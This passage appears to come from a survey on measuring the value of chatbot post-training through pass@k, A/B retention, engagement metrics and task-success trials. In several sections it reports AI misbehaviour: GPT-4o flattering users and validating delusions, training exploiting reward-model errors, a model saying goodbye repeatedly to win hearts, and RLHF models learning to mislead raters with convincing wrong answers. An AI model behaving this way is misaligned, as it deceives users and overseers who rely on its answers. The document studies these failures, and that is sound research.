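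In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. The trained versions were ahead on pass@1, but the base models caught up and often overtook them on pass@$k$ when $k$ was large. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve. Alibaba saw part of this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had first learned from a larger model's answers. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 pass@1 from 55.0% to 67.6%, while pass@64 stayed at 90.0%. Training it instead to match a larger model's token probabilities raised the scores to 74.4% and 93.3%, and used about a tenth of the computing time. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference in pass@64 is a single problem.

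One objection is that a large $k$ rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score 0.1% on pass@1 and 64% on pass@1,024. A large $k$ also helps a base model that often reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, so some of Yue's critics have proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound. Others have reported that models trained with much longer reinforcement learning solve problems that the base model never solved in many attempts. If so, the early result may describe short training runs better than RLVR in general.

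DeepSeek's view of where the ability comes from is close to Yue's. It attributes R1-Zero's success partly to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. That selection still matters to someone who asks a chatbot a question once, because they get one attempt and usually can't tell which of 64 different answers is right. For them, pass@1 is much closer to usefulness. Pass@64 matters more to a programmer whose tests can automatically pick out a working program.

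## Usage and retention

Win rates and benchmarks score a chatbot's answers. The operator of a live service can also track whether people reply to an answer, ask for another version, press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. To find out how a change in training affects this behaviour, the operator runs an A/B test, which compares users randomly assigned to the new model with those assigned to the old one.

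The main problem with raw usage figures is that they reflect much besides training. Random assignment removes this problem. In an A/B test, both groups pay the same price, use the same app and see the same news, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. The cause may still be the model's speed rather than its answers.

### What operators count

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with companions and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, define several measures for it. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session, and the retry rate is the share of answers that users ask the chatbot to regenerate. Retention on day $X$ is

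$$R_X = \frac{\text{users active on day } X \text{ after their first conversation}}{\text{all users who had a first conversation}}.$$

Retention is the slowest of these to measure. A 30-day figure takes at least 30 days, and each user has to stay with the same model throughout.

For its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta uses two other measures, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, call engagement breadth and depth:

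$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods, such as days, in which user $i$ was active, $S_i$ is that user's total use, and $A_i$ is 1 if they used the chatbot at all and 0 otherwise. Depth therefore averages over active users only, which can make it misleading. Suppose 40 people in the old model's group send ten messages each. The new model's group also has 40 people who send ten each, but the new model attracts ten more people, who send two each. Depth falls from 10 to 8.4, although nobody uses the chatbot less.

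Companies usually publish the relative change, or lift. If retention rises from 20% to 21%, that is a gain of one percentage point but a lift of 5%.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose 20% of the old model's users return on day 30 and 21% of the new model's users do, with 10,000 users in each group. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0057,$$

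or 0.57 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so it runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. It includes zero, and the operator can't rule out chance.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

users. In this example that is about 25,600 per group. Detecting half a point would take about four times as many.

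The largest services can easily find that many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A test on 1% of them, split into two equal groups, could detect a change of about a tenth of a percentage point. An operator can be certain that a difference this small is real and still not know whether it matters.

### Chai's reward-model trials

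Chai's trials measured retention directly, though with a small and now very old model. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. It wrote four answers to each message, and a reward model with 124 million parameters chose which one the user saw.

Like RLHF, this method shifts the answers people see towards those that a reward model scores highly. It isn't preference training in the strict sense, because the reward model learned from users' behaviour rather than from comparisons of two answers, and the chatbot's own weights never changed. Chai could switch the method on and off while keeping everything else the same.

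Chai tested three reward models on new users for 30 days. The table compares each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user won't ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest improvement in retention, so an operator who used length as a quick substitute for retention would have picked the weakest one. A conversation can run long because the user enjoys it or because the chatbot keeps getting something wrong.

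These lifts are relative, so their practical size depends on the starting rate. If 10% of users normally returned on day 30, a lift of 30.3% would add about three percentage points. The paper is also unfinished, with placeholders where some of the figures should be.

In another trial, Irvine and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning. Switching to Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J, lengthened conversations by 16.4%. Adding the reward model to Chai's own version lengthened them by 36.9%, and doing both lengthened them by 54.3%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the order in which we count the two changes makes little difference to how much credit each gets. The reward model accounts for about twice as much of the gain in conversation length as the better fine-tuning. That ratio depends on how different the two fine-tuned models were, and conversation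 length had already proved a poor guide to retention.

Chai also trained reward models on users' ratings of one to four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a rating would be at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, and one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Irvine and colleagues infer that avoiding bad answers matters more than finding excellent ones. This fits the suggestion from the 2023 dispute that RLHF's commercial value lay mainly in preventing bad answers, though people chatting with a fictional character may be bothered by different mistakes than people asking for help at work.

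### Training on Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the effect of one part of the reward in a much larger model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot give about 0.1% of answers a heart, called a Love reaction. Meta trained a reward model on a million answers to predict these reactions. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave this prediction. All three also received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety.

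Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions per million answers | Change | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, so the same change earned more hearts from users but scored lower on a measure based on annotators' judgements. Length can't explain the extra hearts, because average answer length changed by 2% or less. The main change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

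The chatbot learned to end conversations because people often leave a heart as they finish one. In the training data, an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't left.

The smaller of the two gains is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many prompts and some people give hearts far more freely than others. If this clustering increased the variance by more than about 17%, the smaller gain would no longer be significant. The 28% gain would still be significant if the variance increased ninefold.

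Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearted answers on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But satisfaction may cause people both to give hearts and to return. Even if hearts did increase retention, Love reactions are so rare that the 28% gain is only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

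The experiment's baseline model had already been trained on annotators' preferences. The test therefore measured what users' approval added to that training, and didn't compare a model that had preference training with one that hadn't.

### Meta's character chatbots

The 2026 study of Meta's characters covers 15 versions of a chatbot built on Llama 3.1. Meta released the last eight to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 and tested each for seven days. Seven of the eight increased both breadth and depth. V14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

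These lifts can't be credited to preference training, because a new version typically combined more SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and sometimes a new feature. Two narrower tests each isolated one choice within the reinforcement-learning stage. In one, Meta trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or older ones. The recent prompts gave 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth. In the other, GRPO gave 1.5% more breadth than a form of DPO that trains on freshly generated answers. The details of this stage therefore affect usage, but neither test included a model trained without the stage.

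A product feature that let users ask the characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as a better training algorithm did.

V12 was the failure among the eight versions. Meta's reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, which is unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testers. Breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

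Higher usage also accompanied weaker performance in mathematics and programming. V7, the last version before the public launch, scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size. On the MBPP programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. People who want to talk to a character may never notice the difference, but anyone who took the usage figures as a sign of general usefulness would be wrong about mathematics and code.

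Meta also tried predicting thumbs-up reactions but decided not to use the predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and instead gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored wordy answers higher than questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.

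### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o with a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and had to withdraw it within days. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was then one of ChatGPT's main models, and OpenAI had been updating its personality and helpfulness every few months. Each update repeated SFT and then reinforcement learning, with a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

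The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that these users liked the model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.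 OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results, and it decided to release the model based on the results.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It later said that the launch was the wrong decision and that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

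Reporting by The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, suggests that retention played a part in the decision. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the same reporting, describes daily and weekly return rates as ChatGPT's key measures of success.

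Warning signs had appeared earlier, but they could be mistaken for praise. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that OpenAI's leaders began receiving emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

This is the clearest public case of training on approval that raised approval and made the answers worse. It is weaker evidence about what caused the harm, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with only the thumbs reward removed. It also hasn't published the size of the gains in its A/B test. The case doesn't show that preference training always produces flattery. OpenAI says the older mixture of rewards had limited flattery, so the outcome depended on which judgements the training used and how much weight each had.

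### Do people prefer flattery?

OpenAI's A/B test can't show why users liked the April model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people that tested the effect of flattery directly.

In the first experiment, 804 people each read about a dispute posted on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI answer that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

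| Effect of the agreeable version | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief of having been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In the second experiment, both versions were the same model with different instructions, so agreement alone raised the ratings. A developer who ran this as an A/B test would have credited the agreeable version with better answers, even though it left people less willing to apologize or make amends.

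The 13% figure has two limitations. First, participants reported what they thought they would do, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone returned. Second, the comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to call the user's conduct morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may reflect a dislike of being criticized, and it might have been smaller with a chatbot that judged each case fairly.

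Participants described the two versions as objective about equally often. This is a problem for approval-based measures, because people can't rate a chatbot lower for flattery they haven't noticed.

### Sycophancy without users' votes

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when nobody has rewarded flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026) found this effect in Olmo 3's DPO stage. After each training stage, the researchers asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved it wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, although both versions had answered every question correctly before the challenge.

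The DPO data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. The likely source is the models that wrote the answers. In the delta-learning half of the data, the large Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one that wrote the rejected answers. Training on this half with the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers were preferred, reduced the rate of giving in to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The DPO-trained model had apparently learned a difference between the large and small models that was not visible in any single pair.

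DPO doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3's preference pairs came from many models, with a GPT judge choosing between answers, and its sycophancy fell slightly during the DPO stage. When the researchers replaced those pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test whether people liked the more compliant ones. If users react as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, a developer could gain approval from a trait it didn't intend to train.

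### Real choices, slow feedback

Usage has an advantage over every measure based on paid raters because the people in an A/B test bring their own problems, know what they meant to ask, and live with the results. A user who pays a penalty because of a wrong tax answer may stop using the chatbot, so retention can in principle reveal errors that a quick reading misses.

That correction often comes too late for the test to detect. It may come a year later, and Meta's tests lasted a week. It also depends on users recognizing that the chatbot caused the problem, and someone who has fallen out with a friend after getting flattering advice may never make that connection.

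A chatbot that works well may even score lower on retention. *Rewarding Chatbots* treats longer conversations as a sign of success. That is reasonable for entertainment, but a person who gets a working spreadsheet formula on the first try has no reason to send a second message. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that a model selected for return visits might learn to teach people less in each session. Its author thought this pressure had been weak so far, because a test gives a developer only one bit of information per proposed update, which is whether to keep it. The pressure becomes much stronger when developers also include users' reactions in the reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

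Other features of a service affect how large a training gain appears. When Chai deliberately delayed its answers, conversations became 3% shorter with a one-second delay and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. A preference-trained model that writes longer answers, and so takes longer to finish them, could lose some of its advantage this way. People who open an app every morning out of habit will probably return whichever model answers them, while new users with several free alternatives may leave after one bad reply. Price and marketing are the same for both groups in a test, but they help determine which kind of user takes part. The same improvement in training could therefore produce a large gain in retention at one company and almost none at another.

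The most useful test for the dispute between Christiano and Habryka would be to give some new users an SFT model and others the RLHF model made from it, at the same speed and in the same interface, and follow both groups for a month. None of the trials described here made that comparison. A company has little commercial reason to run such a test and publish the results, because it would have to give thousands of new customers a model it expected to be worse and then tell competitors how much the extra training helped.

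## Task success

Task success is the share of tasks a chatbot completes correctly. Depending on the task, an evaluator runs the chatbot's program against tests, has an expert grade its report, or compares its answer with a known correct one. Unlike win rates and retention, this measure can catch errors that users never notice.

### The model alone and the person using it

An evaluator can hand the whole task to the model and check what comes back. Alternatively, a person does the task with the model's help and the evaluator checks the person's work. A person's chance of success is then roughly

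$$P(\text{model suggests a right answer}) \times P(\text{user adopts it}) + P(\text{user succeeds some other way}).$$

Testing a model alone leaves out the user's part in task success, because the model receives a complete description of the problem and its answer goes straight to the grader. When a user is involved, the model has only the details the user thought to mention, and the user has to recognize a good answer.

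In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, chose a level of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

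| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models advising a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Models advising a person | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

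The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the 95% they reached when they saw the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Users named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models mentioned one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users listed, 39% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

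Standard tests did not predict this. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In several, the model scored above 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of users named a relevant condition. Language models simulating patients did better than real users, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real users.

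The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. But it shows how a benchmark could miss a training stage's contribution. Teaching a chatbot to ask about missing symptoms might help users a great deal without changing the chatbot's exam score. Preference training could teach this habit, but it could also discourage it, since Meta found that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question.

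People with more relevant knowledge may lose less of a model's accuracy when they use it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know better than the general public which findings to report and which suggestions to believe, although the two trials also differed in their cases and questions.

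### Approval without correctness

The medical trials used finished chatbots, so they can't show what any one training stage added. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT models with the RLHF models made from them and measured both approval and correctness.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions with PPO, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other using a reward model trained on Arena votes. In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for algorithmic problems. Raters had three minutes to judge each argument or ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which model had written each one, and they earned more for judging correctly.

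| From SFT to RLHF | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. An evaluator who had only the approval figures would have credited RLHF with a gain of 6 to 14 points. In the first column, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

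We can estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If correctness stays the same, approving one more wrong answer raises approval and the raters' error rate by the same amount, while approving one more correct answer raises approval and lowers the error rate by the same amount. The increase in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the increases in approval and error rate. For the programs, this is $(14.3 + 14.4)/2 \approx 14$ points, so practically all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. With the Arena reward, about 8 of the 9.4 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. With the other reward, raters approved about 11 points more wrong answers and 5 points fewer correct ones.

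The SFT model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on tests they wrote themselves. Wrong programs from the SFT model typically failed the first test, while some from the RLHF model passed all of them. Raters put at least as much effort into checking the RLHF model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

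The problem came from basing the reward on judgements that could accept plausible mistakes as correct, not from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models got more answers right and misled raters far less often.

The programming result is weaker evidence about preference training than it first appears. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because raters also wrote mostly simple tests, and it agreed with individual raters' verdicts nearly as well as other raters did. Still, this training is closer to RLVR with poor tests than to RLHF.

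Raters in the question-answering experiment had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Raters with more time might have caught more errors, though many people who vote on chatbot answers are probably in a hurry too. Both models were small by current standards, so these figures don't show how much RLHF misleads raters today.

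### Base models in users' hands

Two older studies had people work with both base and post-trained models. Those models are long obsolete, but we need this kind of comparison to judge the dispute over what deserves credit for chatbot gains.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had 342 crowd workers answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half of them with a model's help. With the base GPT-3 model, davinci, users got 48% of the questions right. With text-davinci-001, an instruction-tuned version, they got 69% right and needed 1.8 queries per question instead of 2.7. With text-babbage-001, a much smaller instruction-tuned model, they got 52% right, so post-training made up for a large difference in size. The comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from that of using human preferences, because it covers all of text-davinci-001's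 post-training.

Users partly made up for the missing training by changing how they asked. One person using davinci found that typing "cancer is caused by..." for the model to finish worked better than asking a question. Users with more practice might therefore have narrowed the gap, much as a good prompt did for GPT-3 in the InstructGPT comparisons.

In the same study's crossword task, users rated text-davinci-001 the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it led to significantly more correct letters on only one. On another puzzle, users of the two instruction-tuned models did worse than users of the other models. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident mistakes misled these users. When one user asked text-davinci-001 which vice president had resigned from office, it answered Richard Nixon.

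In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no model, some had one that completed their code as they typed, and some had one they could chat with. The models received the task description only if the programmer typed it in.

Programmers took 400 seconds per task on average without a model. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds, the larger Code Llama model 64 and GPT-4o 60, while the smaller Code Llama added 10 seconds. Only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

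Benchmark scores were a rough guide to the time saved. The larger Code Llama scored 19% higher than the smaller one on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and its chat users finished tasks about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama, but its chat users were only about 8% faster, and the confidence interval included no difference. Preferences were a worse guide. Programmers accepted only 5% of the larger Code Llama's code completions and 9% of the smaller one's, although only the larger model saved time. In the chat window, the larger model took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller one, and some users complained about the delay.

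Mozannar and colleagues used the base versions of Code Llama for code completion and the instruction-tuned versions for chat. Programmers performed about equally well with the completion and chat versions of the same model type, but they rated chat as significantly more helpful. Because the interface changed along with the training, we can't credit the higher ratings to either one. The pattern would fit Ajeya Cotra's view in 2023 that a convenient chat window explained much of the excitement about ChatGPT.

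### Software tasks before post-training

Newer studies can test models on whole software tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a repair works. The model usually acts as an agent, with software that lets it run commands, read the results and edit files. Base models do badly in this setup because it requires following instructions.

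*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the setup for base models by presenting the work as a log for the model to continue. The first three steps of the log come from another model that has been post-trained, and the researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution. The base model receives one hint if it tries to submit before editing anything or repeats itself, and gets no other help.

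The researchers tracked their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. It solved 10.2% of the tasks at the end of the second stage and 27.3% at the end of the third. The last two stages raised this only to 30.7%. Some of the progress barely showed on conventional benchmarks. During the final third of stage three, for example, the share of tasks solved rose by 4.35 points while the average benchmark score rose by 0.09.

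More text and computation may not have produced the jump alone. The second stage of pretraining included questions with answers and examples of following instructions. In stage three, the researchers added records resembling agents' work and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on. Pretraining therefore gets credit here for some material that is close to SFT data.

The model's behaviour suggests what each kind of data contributed. During the second stage, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%, but the model still rarely produced a working repair. After the third stage, it edited and tested code much more often, and the share of attempts that produced a usable change rose from 36% to 64%.

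Qin and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of two other models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5.

| | Qwen base | Qwen post-trained | MiMo base | MiMo post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
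| Left the code unchanged | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

Much of MiMo's gain came from changing code on more tasks. The base version solved about 58% of the tasks on which it changed any code, and the post-trained version about 75%. If the base version would have done equally well on the tasks it left alone, changing code on more tasks accounts for between 53% and 69% of the 36-point gain, depending on whether we count that change or the higher solve rate first. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 28% to 36%. The assumption is generous to the base versions, since a model probably leaves the code unchanged more often on hard tasks.

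The researchers call this comparison descriptive because the post-trained models ran in the ordinary agent setup and the base models in the adapted one. Base models' results depend heavily on the setup. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen's base model solved 33% with the chosen log format but only 4% when the whole log was in JSON. Post-training would have appeared to add about 16 percentage points with the chosen format and about 45 with JSON.

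In a further test, four base models received the same light SFT on 70,000 examples. The two weaker models, which had solved about 7% of the tasks, gained about 12 points, and the two stronger ones gained about 3. How much SFT adds therefore depends on what the base model can already do.

For Qwen3.5-35B, this also gives a fairer comparison of post-training methods, because both fine-tuned versions ran in the ordinary setup. The model solved 37.5% of tasks after the light SFT and 49.4% after Alibaba's own post-training. The difference of about 12 points could have come from more or better SFT, RLVR or preference training in Alibaba's longer process, and we would need scores from the steps in between to know which.

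### Computation and algorithms in professional work

Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali estimate how much people benefit at work from better models. The first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no model. Each tenfold increase in a model's training computation made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

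Merali (2025) published the second experiment under the same main title. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment, again with one of 13 models or none. Experts graded the work out of seven, and a grade of at least five doubled the $15 payment. Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and increased basic earnings per minute by 81%.

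Each later year of a model's release reduced the time taken by about 8%. Merali divided this gain between computation and everything else. A tenfold increase in computation went with a reduction of 0.0608 in the logarithm of time, and training computation grew about 6.2-fold a year, so

$$\underbrace{0.083}_{\text{total per year}} = \underbrace{0.0608 \times \log_{10} 6.2}_{\text{computation: } 0.048} + \underbrace{0.035}_{\text{the rest}}.$$

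These rounded figures give computation 58% of the gain, and the paper's abstract gives it 56%. Merali attributes the rest to algorithmic progress.

The split between computation and algorithms is much less certain than it looks. The estimate for computation has a p-value of about 0.31, which implies a standard error almost as large as the estimate. Even if we treat the yearly total as exact, the 95% confidence interval for computation's share runs from well below zero to about 170%, so the data are compatible with computation having contributed none of the gain or all of it. The two slopes also come from separate regressions. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better algorithms, so the slope for computation probably includes some of the algorithms' effect.

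The split also doesn't correspond to the training stages. Merali's "algorithmic progress" includes better architectures and data as well as alignment, so SFT and preference training both fall into the remainder, an uncertain 44%. The split therefore doesn't show how much RLHF alone contributed to office work.

When the models did the writing and analysis tasks alone, each tenfold increase in computation raised their quality grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. People working with a model scored about 4.3 regardless of which one they had, so they improved on the weak models' work but made the strongest models' work worse. A participant with one of the best models could probably have earned the bonus more reliably by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

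This result differs from that of the translation experiment, where better models led to better grades. A translator gives the model the complete source text, whereas a consultant has to explain what the client wants, so the model may receive less of the information it needs. Whatever the reason, a training stage could greatly improve a model's own work but have no measurable effect on the quality of its users' work.

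### Finished models on paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Developers changed pretraining, post-training and the agents' tools over those 13 months, and the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

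Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which gave six models 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the available marks, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. In November, Epoch tested their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

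Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often set the difficulty based on what earlier models could do, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Real work also requires a model to find out what it needs to know before it starts. The 17-point gap could come from any training stage, because the two companies' models differ in all of them.

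Completing more tasks doesn't always lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match, either. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and persuade people to use it. A training stage that doubled the amount of working code would look much more valuable if we counted code than if we counted releases.

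### Cost, noise and the choice of tasks

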